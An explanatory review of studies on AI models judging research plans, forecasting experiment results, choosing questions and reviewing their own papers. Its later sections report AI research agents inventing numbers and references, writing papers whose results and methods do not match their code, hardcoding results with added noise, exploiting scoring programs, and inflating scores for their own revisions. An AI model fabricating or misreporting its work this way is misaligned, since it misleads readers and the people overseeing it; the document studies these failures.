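
- **Training to be agreeable.** A Qwen model rejected 19.0% of the weak plans before its developer trained it to follow instructions and 19.2% afterwards, so this training probably isn't the cause.
- **Model size.** In the same family, a model with 35 billion parameters rejected fewer weak plans than one with 2 billion.
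- **Missing literature.** ScholarEval, a judge that searches earlier papers, still approved 65.7% of the weak plans at the strictest cutoff they tried.
- **Memory of the papers.** On 2026 submissions, which were too recent for the selected models' training data, the false-positive rate was 77.5%, slightly higher than on the full set.

The models probably rejected so many strong plans because the strict prompt told them to treat missing information as a reason for rejection. A short extract always leaves out some of what a full paper contains, so a judge that follows this instruction literally can reject any plan. It is less likely that the models were finding flaws the reviewers had missed, because they rejected 61.3% of the strong plans whose papers ICLR had chosen for a talk or a spotlight, compared with 63.8% of all strong plans.

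### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

A sound study can still find that its method doesn't work. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well experts can predict whether a method will work, using ideas from their earlier comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human researchers.

They recruited 43 researchers and gave each a random, anonymous idea on a topic that the researcher had picked. Claude had written 24 of the ideas and people had written 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Then 58 expert reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. The average scores out of 10 were:

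| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores on each measure, but 43 projects are too few to show that they were better. The evidence for the larger fall in the AI ideas' scores is stronger, because it compares each idea's score with its own earlier score and uses the human ideas as a baseline.

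The experts' early scores barely predicted which projects would turn out well. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after the work was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas, and the correlation for excitement about AI ideas was −0.32. The samples are too small to rule out a modest positive relation, and different reviewers gave the two sets of scores, which adds noise. Even so, a judge model that reproduced the experts' early ratings perfectly would have predicted the results poorly and overrated the AI ideas.

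Si and colleagues compared the comments reviewers made before and after each study was run. Beforehand, many reviewers assumed that the method would succeed and asked how interesting success would be. Afterwards, reviewers looked at the results and also noticed missing baselines and high computing requirements, which hardly anyone had mentioned earlier.

Some AI ideas were also too ambitious for a small project. In one, native speakers of several languages were to rate a model's answers, which a reviewer had called a potentially major contribution. The researcher used a language model instead of the native speakers to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human evaluation. Researchers replaced human raters in six of the AI ideas and none of the human ones, but the gap remained when Si and colleagues excluded those six.

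All the ideas were about ways of prompting language models, and a 2024 model wrote the AI ideas. The size of the gap may differ for newer models or other kinds of research.

### Forecasting which method will win

Models do better at predicting which of two methods will score higher. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that the same paper had compared on at least three benchmarks, or standard tests. Nearly all of the papers' ideas came from people. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on 6,000 older pairs and gave it access to earlier papers. The model read a description of both methods and predicted which one would win on more of the benchmarks.

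The fine-tuned judge was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 was right on about 52%, and other leading models of the time did about as well. Wen and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so a model that guessed afresh each time would score only 25%. The models without fine-tuning may therefore have had some useful knowledge that they applied inconsistently, although Wen and colleagues call their results no better than guessing.

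Human experts did not do well either. Wen and colleagues had 25 language-technology researchers predict the results of 45 pairs, with five people judging each pair. The majority vote was right on 48.9% of pairs, compared with 64.4% for the fine-tuned judge. Choosing the best expert on each topic after seeing the results raised the human score to 60.0%. The judge got seven more pairs right than the majority, so the test is clearer evidence that the task is hard for people than of how much better the model is.

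The judge's hardest test used unpublished ideas from Si and colleagues' follow-up, some written by Claude and some by people. The judge correctly predicted whether the idea would beat its baseline in 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). This is promising because the results could not have been in the training data, but random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. If most of the new ideas failed, always choosing the baseline might also have scored well.

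Later studies support the main result but show that training on past outcomes doesn't transfer equally well to every field. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small, 8-billion-parameter model on results from public leaderboards. It correctly predicted 77.1% of language-technology comparisons, while GPT-5, without such training, predicted 61.1%. In other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, both were right about 46% of the time. These figures also count inconsistent answers as wrong.

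### Forecasting experiments that AI systems propose

An AI research system has to judge its own proposals, which may differ from published methods. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 18,438 pairs of programs that AI agents had written for machine-learning contests. DeepSeek V3.2 picked the better program in 61.5% of pairs and GPT-5.1 in 58.8%. Accuracy fell to 31.1% when the judge had to pick the best program from a longer list.

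Even this modest skill was useful for deciding which programs to run. Zheng and colleagues built an agent that wrote many programs, used a model's predictions to discard the less promising ones and ran the rest. It reached its results six times faster than an agent that ran everything, and its final scores were 6% better. The agent could do well despite many wrong predictions because it still tested the programs it kept.

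In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and asked them to predict how much a score would change as well as whether it would rise or fall. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 proposed changes to working programs for eight contest tasks, then carried them out. Five models predicted the new scores from the proposed changes and the code alone.

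| Judge | Correct direction | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 |

If predictions and outcomes follow bell curves, the idea a judge ranks first brings, on average, a fraction √R² of the gain from the best idea. Claude Opus 5.5 has an R² of 0.49, so its top-ranked idea would bring an average of 70% of that gain. All five models underestimated large changes, so a system that relied on their predictions could undervalue its best ideas.

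Three of the judges had also written some of the ideas, so this was a direct test of self-evaluation. After Bansal and colleagues adjusted for each judge's general optimism, these three were no more optimistic about their own ideas than the other judges were. Any difference was very small compared with the normal spread of results. Judges may favor their own ideas less when they forecast a measurable score than when they rate quality.

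Bansal and colleagues asked the models to make half of the ideas plausible but harmful, to get a balance of good and bad outcomes. This made the test easier in one respect than real use, where a system chooses among ideas that are all meant to help and are probably harder to tell apart. Even so, the intent behind an idea did not reliably predict its effect. GPT-6 Astra's attempts to improve a program succeeded 62% of the time, and 15% of its attempts to make one worse improved it.

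Records of past experiments can improve forecasts more than using a better model does. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts on 2,653 real experiments on training and running language models. Claude Opus 5's rankings of proposed changes by expected benefit had an average correlation of 0.51 with the actual results. Giving it records of other experiments from the same setting raised the correlation to 0.77. Records from different settings also helped, but less.

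In one setting, Wang and colleagues compared 13 models and found that the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without them. Raising Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest level increased its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest level increased it to 0.89. A research system should therefore keep the results of its failed experiments and show them to the judge.

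Forecasts are also improving. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models have closed half of the gap between repeating the last experiment's score and making the best possible predictions. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by October 2030.

### Why a defined comparison is easier

Part of the contrast comes from how researchers score the judgments. Suppose a judge from SoundnessBench saw one strong and one weak plan, chose whichever it had approved, and guessed if it had approved both or neither. Under the standard prompt, the average model would be right 59% of the time and GPT-5.4 would be right 70% of the time, similar to the figures for forecasting which of two programs would win. Conversely, if one plan in five were sound, even a judge that approved 77% of sound plans and only 23% of unsound ones would find that 54% of its approved plans were unsound.

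Comparing planned studies also cancels out a judge's general leniency. Approving a single study depends on a cutoff, and SoundnessBench shows that the prompt's wording can easily shift it.

The type of task also matters. In a forecast, someone has already chosen the data, the baseline and the measure of success, whereas a judge of an open plan has to decide whether those choices can support the conclusion. The judge also has to decide how much each flaw should count without a score to go by, and a single missing control may outweigh all the plan's strengths.

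Some evidence suggests that forecasts also get worse as questions become more open. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right on 14–26% of the questions, and human experts on about 20%. Models generally did best on multiple-choice questions, worse when they had to describe the result in their own words, and worst when they had to give a number.

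One important advantage the experts had in that test was knowing when they could predict an outcome. They were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they considered impossible to predict without an experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they thought the outcome was. But Zheng and colleagues found that a model's confidence tracked its accuracy when it compared two programs, so the problem may be limited to more open questions.

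An AI system can correctly forecast the result of an unsound study. One task in Bansal and colleagues' test was to predict which online requests for a free pizza would succeed. Claude Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column that showed whether the giver's username was known, and Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted a very large improvement. But a request has a known giver only if someone has sent the pizza, so the column probably reveals the answer. A system that chose experiments by predicted score alone would rank this one near the top, so it also needs a separate check for soundness.

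## Judging which research questions are worth pursuing

*TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing a research question, from tactical taste, which is choosing experiments once the question is fixed. Researchers can measure a model's explicit judgment of either kind by asking which option it prefers, but more often they infer its judgment from what it proposes or does. These two measures may disagree, because a model that proposes good studies may be unable to say which of them is best.

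### Choosing experiments for a fixed question

Jaffe and Sherburn infer taste from what a model does. Their test, TasteVal, has eight machine-learning tasks, each with a fixed goal and a numerical score. They keep the tasks secret but published a similar one as an example. In the example, the participant picks 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The goal is for a small language model trained on that text to predict new text as accurately as possible.

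The model under test describes experiments and interprets their results, but it can't write or run the code. Claude Opus 4.8 does that for every participant, without being told whether the participant is a person or a model. Differences in score should therefore come from the choice of experiments, not coding skill. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who worked under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt became the baseline. The main result is a "compute multiplier", which is 2 if, for example, the expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a certain score and the model needs 10.

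Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its advantage over the experts could be slight or more than fourfold. The interval is wide mainly because results varied widely between tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight. The figure is also indirect, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and converted the results into expert units.

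Models' speed has improved much faster than their final results. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, while their final score relative to the experts' has doubled about every 15 months.

### Taste or optimization

One objection to TasteVal is that it gives the model a goal and rewards it for improving a number. Jaffe and Sherburn accept much of this, stating that the test leaves out the choice of problems and that progress so far has "relied on shallow and moderate optimization", such as tuning settings and adapting known methods.

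Claude Fable 5.0 also searched the literature and classified 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty. None contained a major component that was missing from earlier work, and neither did about 1,600 experiments from the most efficient runs. The experts' submissions didn't either, so the tasks may not give anyone much reason to invent something in 40 hours of computing.

Real research questions rarely come with a score, so Jaffe and Sherburn created versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method from the models. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts in the baseline had seen the scoring method. Still, the result suggests that part of the models' skill depends on having a clear number to improve.

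The strongest argument for TasteVal is that a model can't raise its score by writing a persuasive proposal. It must choose an experiment before anyone knows the result, and a bad choice uses up computing time. Separating design from coding doesn't seem to distort the results much, since Claude Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 with a separate coder and 0.80 when it did everything itself. Efficient experiments are useful once someone has found a question worth answering, so TasteVal measures an important part of research taste. However, a high score is not evidence that a model would choose good questions.

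### Competing with a political scientist

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested research questions and study designs separately. Their SnyderBench compares AI proposals with the work of James Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics who was Hall's doctoral advisor. They gave 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste. Each model tried 15 times to propose an important question about cause and effect in American politics and a study that could answer it. This produced more than 260 usable proposals.

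Doctoral students and AI judges compared each proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. They chose which design would answer its own question more convincingly and, assuming that nobody yet knew either answer, which proposal would teach more about something important. The test measures the proposing models' taste indirectly, through what they wrote, while the AI judges gave explicit judgments.

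The graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but they preferred the designs of almost all the leading models released since January 2026 to Snyder's. Older models often compared states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which makes it hard to separate the policy's effect from other differences between the states. The newer ones looked for natural experiments, where events outside the researcher's control create comparable groups. But graders found the newer models' questions substantially less valuable than Snyder's.

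The comparison probably overrates the AI designs. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and standards for this kind of evidence have risen. Snyder also had to use existing data, while nobody has carried out the models' proposals. The newer models' large lead over GPT-4 is harder to dismiss, however, because both were compared with the same papers.

The comparison of research questions favors Snyder because highly cited papers are the successes of a long career, chosen with hindsight, while the models' proposals include their ordinary attempts. A fairer test, which Hall and Myers say they would like to run, would compare the models' best questions with questions Snyder has not yet published.

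A more basic problem is that the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better, though they could still have favored Snyder's questions overall. If two graders each preferred Snyder's question in 70% of pairs, independently of each other, they would agree in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs, even if neither could tell a good AI question from a bad one. Such judgments can show a gap between two groups of questions, but they help little in choosing a single question to study.

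Hall and Myers offer two explanations for the gap. Models may not have learned what makes a political question important, or there may be no shared standard for them to learn. They also suggest that people may value a question partly because a person asked it. This preference could explain the gap in a blind comparison only if the graders could recognize AI writing.

Experts can sometimes agree about what is worth doing, even if agreement about questions in one field is low. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) estimated in *TASTE* that AI safety researchers had 77% agreement when choosing between proposals, after the researchers had discussed their disagreements and the team had kept only confident judgments.

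### Matching what a field does next

Zhong and colleagues use a research community's later choices to judge which questions matter, instead of asking experts. For their IdeaTaste test, six models drew on the literature up to 2025 to write more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science. The test compares these proposals with about 11,600 papers from January to August 2026. The researchers infer the models' taste from the proposals and never ask a model to choose between them.

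A judge model compared each paper with the most similar proposals on five points: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Rarer matches counted more. To get a human standard, Zhong and colleagues compared the 2026 papers with one another in the same way.

The proposals reached about 26% of the human level for citing the same literature and 18% for ideas. The human level for ideas is only 11–14%, depending on the area, because researchers in the same field seldom do the same thing. The models therefore matched about 2% of the ideas in the papers. They still fell short of the human level when they wrote up to 17 times as many proposals.

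Zhong and colleagues conclude that models find a community's research directions more easily than its approaches. This need not contradict SnyderBench, where the models were strongest on designs, because a design can be excellent without matching a published one. Matching an approach is also harder than matching a problem even for people. Among human-written papers on machine learning systems, for example, 28% shared a problem with another paper, but only 4% shared an approach.

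The models also had help finding directions. Two of the four setups assigned each proposal a topic. When DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote about automated research with no assigned topic, its proposals covered 36 distinct tasks, while the same number of human papers covered 200. With assigned topics it covered 125, and when it could also see earlier AI proposals it covered 192. The result is therefore weak evidence that a model can choose its own directions well.

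### When nobody else has the idea

IdeaTaste counts an unmatched proposal as a miss, so it gives no credit for a good idea that the field takes up two years later. Many papers from early 2026 also describe work that began in 2025, so a model scores well by proposing what researchers were already doing.

A model that matches more human ideas does not always write better proposals. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek V4 Flash matched far fewer and got the highest rating, 46.9. These ratings cover only 16 proposals per model, but the difference is large.

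Zhong and colleagues used the same blind review to check whether unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers, with half of each group having no counterpart in the other. The average scores were:

| | Overall rating | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| AI proposals that matched a paper | 39.2 | 54.2 |
| AI proposals that matched no paper | 37.9 | 46.6 |
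| Papers that matched a proposal | 50.0 | 69.0 |
| Papers that matched no proposal | 49.0 | 72.4 |

Reviewers expected the unmatched proposals to succeed least often, which Zhong and colleagues took as a sign of weaker research directions. But the reviewers rated the unmatched proposals only 1.3 points lower overall than the matched ones. They also thought that 86% of the AI proposals were AI-written, which may have influenced their scores. In Si and colleagues' follow-up, experts' early ratings barely predicted which projects would turn out well.

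The averages make it unlikely that most unmatched proposals are overlooked good ideas, but a few could still be very good, and a research system may need only a few. Matching is therefore more useful for measuring how far a model's choice of questions differs from a research community's than for deciding which of the model's unusual ideas to reject.

### Predicting a paper's influence

Mahajan and colleagues tested whether a model can tell which papers will become influential. They collected 38 papers from early 2024 on improving language models' reasoning through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. They ranked the papers by how quickly each gained citations over its first 15 months. A model summarized each paper's main idea without the results, and judge models then chose between pairs of ideas.

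Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were all poor at predicting the ranking. It made little difference whether the prompt asked which project to pursue or which had gained citations faster. Longer summaries did not help much either. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the papers' full introductions and methods, its ranking correlated with the real one at 0.525, but those sections often discuss the results.

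The test shows that these models were not excellent at predicting citations, but it could easily have missed a modest skill. With 38 papers, a correlation has to exceed about 0.32 to be clearly different from zero. Every paper also had at least 20 citations, so the models never had to distinguish successful papers from ignored ones. Mahajan and colleagues did not test people on the same task, and models have improved since late 2025.

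According to Jaffe and Sherburn, *HindSight*, a 2026 paper by Jiang, tests models by comparing the ideas they generate with high-impact papers that appeared later. It infers taste from what a model proposes, whereas TastyBench asks the model to choose. It shares a weakness with IdeaTaste, in that even a good idea gets no credit if no influential paper contains it.

Even a model that forecast citations perfectly could misjudge a paper's value. A paper that makes training slightly cheaper, and whose method hundreds of groups adopt within a month, will gain citations much faster than one showing that a test used by a small field gives wrong answers. But the second paper may save that field years of wasted work. Mahajan and colleagues chose citation speed partly because it favors improvements that others can use quickly. They also warn that it may reflect authors' prestige or access to computing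 power. A model trained to predict citations or journal decisions could learn these patterns along with any real ability to judge value.

### Ranking its own proposals

An AI research system mostly needs to choose among its own ideas. Kanke's *rTaste* tests this most directly, by having models rank their ideas and then testing every idea. Six models read seven recent language-technology papers. For each paper, each model proposed five small experiments, once alone and once as a team of copies, and ranked them by how worthwhile they were. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three AI auditors assessed the results.

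The model ranked the auditors' favorite of its five proposed experiments first 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But always choosing the experiment the model wrote first would have worked about as well. The ranking did 3 percentage points better than that rule, with a 95% interval from −8 to 15. A fresh copy of the model that saw only the paper and the five proposals also did about as well.

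The models tended to write down obvious experiments first and then rank them highly. Of the experiments they wrote first, 61% appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that the models had made separately, compared with 35% of those they wrote fifth. In 47% of cases, the models' first choice was the experiment they had written first. A system that follows such a ranking may therefore keep choosing safe extensions of the latest paper.

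Even the advantage over random choice is uncertain, because no person judged the experiments. Two of the three auditors were also among the six models tested, and the models and auditors may agree partly because both tended to rank obvious experiments higher.

AI judges rated 194 of the models' 415 experiments sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that was not obvious. Proposing and running five experiments cost about $15 on average when a model worked alone. At this scale a system can test all five and ignore its own ranking, but it can't do that when each project needs a week of computing.

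## Having an AI system review its own experiments and papers

After running its experiments, an AI system has to judge whether the results support its paper's claims. The first version of The AI Scientist (2024) did this badly. According to *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025), 5 of 12 proposed experiments failed because of coding errors, and several manuscripts contained invented numbers. Newer systems write more convincing papers and often review them, but the reviewing model usually reads only the finished text.

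### The Automated Reviewer

Yamada and colleagues built an Automated Reviewer to grade The AI Scientist's papers. It works in three steps:

1. A program extracts the text from the paper's PDF.
2. The OpenAI model o4-mini reviews the text five times, independently, using the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines. Each review lists strengths and weaknesses, gives scores and recommends acceptance or rejection.
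3. The same model then plays the senior reviewer. It reads the five reviews, looks for a consensus and gives the final verdict.

The Automated Reviewer doesn't search the literature or see the experiment's code. Yamada and colleagues tested it on ICLR papers, including a set from 2025, after o4-mini's training cutoff. For a human baseline, they used the 2021 NeurIPS experiment and measured how well one committee's decisions predicted the other's.

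| | Human committee (NeurIPS 2021) | Automated Reviewer (ICLR 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted papers it also accepts | 48% | 83% |
| Share of rejected papers it accepts (false-positive rate) | 17% | 52% |
| Accuracy | 73% | 63% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that a judge accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. These shares are 48% and 83% for the committee, and 83% and 48% for the Automated Reviewer. The committee mostly errs by rejecting papers that the other committee accepted, while the Automated Reviewer mostly errs by accepting papers that were rejected.

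The difference matters when good papers are rare. If 20 of 100 papers deserve acceptance, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 17 of them and 42 of the others, so 29% of the papers it accepted would be good. The committee would accept about 10 good papers and 14 others, so 41% of the papers it accepted would be good.

Yamada and colleagues also report a higher F1 score for the Automated Reviewer (0.67) than for the NeurIPS committee (0.49). Part of this difference arises because F1 rises with the share of accepted papers, which was about 44% in the 2025 test set and 27% in the NeurIPS set. With 44% accepted, the committee's error rates would give an F1 of about 0.57.

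The Automated Reviewer's leniency depends partly on its prompt. In a smaller test, Yamada and colleagues told the model to reject when uncertain. This cut its false-positive rate from 45% to 18% but raised the share of accepted papers it wrongly rejected from 15% to 41%. Balanced accuracy hardly changed, so they kept the original prompt. A developer who wants to filter out bad papers might prefer the stricter one.

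### Why human papers are a doubtful test

Reviewers can usually assume that the experiments in a human paper took place, but an AI system can write a fluent paper about an experiment it never ran. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) warns that if a system invented all of its ablation studies (experiments that remove one part of a method at a time), a reviewer who saw only the text could not tell. Testing a reviewer on human papers can't show how often the reviewer would miss invented experiments, because few of those papers contain any.

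One of The AI Scientist's papers described an increase in an error measure from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", although lower was better, and named the wrong hardware. The Automated Reviewer raised valid concerns about this paper but only partly identified its main shortcomings.

Yamada and colleagues also use the Automated Reviewer to compare versions of The AI Scientist, and conclude from its scores that newer models write better papers. The papers may well be better, but the scores could also rise if newer models were only better at writing in ways the reviewer rates highly.

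### The three submitted papers

Yamada and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2025 by submitting three AI-written papers to an ICLR workshop that accepted 70% of its submissions. The reviewers knew that some papers were AI-written but not which ones. They scored one paper 6, 7 and 6, which would probably have been enough for acceptance, but scored the other two too low. Yamada and colleagues withdrew the higher-scoring paper, as planned.

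The team reached the same conclusion in its own review, judging one paper barely good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference. The Automated Reviewer also rejected all three by conference standards. With a prompt recalibrated for workshops, it approved only the paper that the workshop reviewers had liked.

This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, since a reviewer that approved one of the three papers at random would have picked the same one a third of the time. People had also done much of the filtering. For the successful paper, they chose one idea from 25, one experimental attempt from 8 and one draft from 24, and checked that the code ran and matched the idea.

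The team examined the successful paper's code and found that the training and test data might overlap, which could make the results look better than they are. A reviewer needs the code to check for this.

### Reviewing the code and data too

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, compared reviews of AI-written papers done with and without access to the underlying work. Their test, ResearchArena, gave 13 computer science topics to three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.4) and Moonshot's Kimi Code (running K2.5). Each agent attempted each topic three times, producing 117 papers in total.

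The agents scored their own ideas, experiments and drafts, and revised any that fell below a threshold, up to three times. The table shows the average change in an agent's score for its own work after a revision:

| | Idea | Experiments | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | +2.1 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| Codex | +0.4 | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| Kimi Code | +3.0 | +2.2 | +1.6 |

Each agent graded its own revisions, so these gains don't prove that the work improved. Kimi Code gave itself a higher score every time it revised an idea, but its finished papers got the lowest scores of the three agents.

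The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside AI tool, then scored the finished papers from the text alone. After that, all three agents reviewed every paper with access to its code, logs and results, and with instructions to check each reported number. The average scores out of 10 were:

| Who wrote the papers | Text only | Text, code and data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.59 |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 |
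| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 |

Judged on their text alone, Claude Code's papers seemed competitive with human work. The Stanford tool gave them a higher average score than human papers that ICLR had rejected, which averaged 5.34. Accepted human papers averaged 5.59. But the tool favored accepting only 41% of Claude Code's papers, compared with 52% of the rejected human papers. Zhang and colleagues had to infer some of these recommendations from the tone of the reviews.

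The lower scores in the second column can't be attributed entirely to the code and data, because the reviewers and their instructions also changed. Reviewers with access to the code and data weren't always stricter, either. Kimi Code gave every agent's papers a higher average score than the text-only tool did, while Codex was by far the harshest reviewer. These differences in severity were larger than any favoritism the agents showed toward their own papers.

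The errors that people confirmed are stronger evidence. Two researchers examined each paper together with its files and AI reviews. The fuller counts on Zhang and colleagues' project page give these totals:

| Papers with the problem, out of 39 per agent | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported results don't match the files | 18 | 4 | 34 |
| Described methods or settings don't match the files | 22 | 3 | 35 |
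| Either mismatch | 28 (72%) | 5 (13%) | 39 (100%) |
| At least one false reference | 14 (36%) | 3 (8%) | 28 (72%) |

The paper itself gives lower mismatch rates of 31%, 5% and 77%, because it counts only papers with both kinds of mismatch. Some of the problems may be minor, and most of the false references named real papers but gave the wrong authors or venue. Codex had the fewest mismatches partly because it ran narrow experiments, many of them too small to support a broad conclusion.

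In one Kimi Code paper, the program generated its results by adding random variation to numbers written into the code. The paper's score fell from 4.40 to 2.67 when reviewers could see the code. But a Claude Code paper reported tests on 87 benchmarks when its files supported only 20, and reviewers with access to those files still gave it an average of 5.33. That was above Claude Code's average, so a serious mismatch did not always lead to a low score.

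### An audit of 75 papers

A checker can test a paper's specific claims instead of giving it an overall score. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) did this in *ScientistOne* for 75 papers, 15 from each of five AI systems. The systems included ScientistOne, which the team had built at Google, and a version of The AI Scientist. The papers covered five computer systems problems, such as reducing the cost of moving data between clouds.

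The audit had four checks:

- **Scores.** Rerun the submitted program and compare its score with the one in the paper.
- **Rule-breaking.** Look for code that exploits the scoring program or contains prewritten answers.
- **References.** Look up each cited paper in academic databases.
- **Methods.** Compare the description in the paper with the code.

ScientistOne invented none of its 337 references, passed all 12 of its score checks, and described its method accurately in 14 of 15 papers. Each of the other four systems repeatedly failed at least one check. Their worst results on each check were 21% of references invented, 42% of papers passing the score check, and 20% of papers describing their method accurately.

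ScientistOne did well partly because it records evidence as it writes. It tags each factual claim in an early draft with a source, such as a line in a log, an entry in a score file or a cited paper. A program checks that the sources exist and that the main score matches. A model then looks for exaggerated claims and unfair comparisons, and a final check compares the finished text with the sources.

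The comparison favors ScientistOne because Meng and colleagues designed both the system and the audit around the same standard. The audit also relied on language models to judge rule-breaking and methods. But rerunning a program and looking up a reference are fairly objective checks, so the other systems' failures on those are hard to dismiss. A paper could still pass all four checks if it accurately reported a badly designed or unimportant study.

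### When the self-review keeps saying no

In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, researchers graded agents' work on questions from the researchers' own unpublished papers. This also showed whether agents could recognize and fix badly designed studies. The experiment included two "shadow evaluations", both using Claude Opus 4.8. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resembles the data given to a model that works with tables. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and access to rented AI chips. The researchers graded the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

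The agents could send drafts to a reviewing subagent, a separate session that saw only the PDF and a NeurIPS review form. It never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, but its usual verdict, "Weak Reject", was milder than the experts' "Reject" and "Strong Reject". The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which ResearchArena also used, did recommend accepting early drafts. Both agents gave its verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports, although the other reviews were much less favorable.

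The self-review raised many of the experts' objections. David Africa, who graded the persona paper, wrote that its main traits "appear hand-picked", and the self-review also called them hand-picked. Viet Nguyen objected that the other agent had tried a few signals and then concluded that none could work. The self-review similarly objected that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not rule out the whole approach.

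This doesn't prove that the subagent could tell good research from bad. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

The agents mostly responded to criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other agent ruled out six approaches in 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the detector it had been asked for could not exist. It still had 110 hours left before the original deadline. Neither agent started over with a fundamentally different approach, and both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

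The agents corrected some specific mistakes, but they didn't rethink the study. The persona agent ran stronger experiments after a bad review, and one of its later tests overturned the paper's main claim. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the error each time.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest several reasons. The reviews listed the most serious flaws among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents may also have taken "Weak Reject" to mean that a few revisions would be enough, and they had no option to give up without submitting a paper. The team disagreed about whether the underlying problem was a lack of creativity, poor judgment or getting stuck on an early idea. When they gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol running in different software, it also kept rejecting its own drafts in self-review and showed many of the same failures.

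Two papers are too few to show how often this happens, and some of the core team were already known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team released the expert reviews and agent logs so others could check their interpretation.

### Detecting a flaw and acting on it

If a self-review finds that a study used only hand-picked examples, the agent can disclose this in the paper or collect a broader sample. Disclosure makes the paper more honest, but only a broader sample strengthens the evidence. AI reviewers may encourage disclosure. In ResearchArena, they often praised papers for being honest about negative results, which Zhang and colleagues say human reviewers would not count as a strength.

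A test of self-review should therefore measure three things separately:

- how many of the experts' main objections the review contains
- whether its verdict reflects how serious they are
- whether the next version changes the data, the design or the question, or only the wording.

The agents in the shadow evaluations did fairly well on the first step and poorly on the third. SoundnessBench found a failure at the second step, where GPT-5.4 noticed a flaw in a plan but approved the plan anyway.

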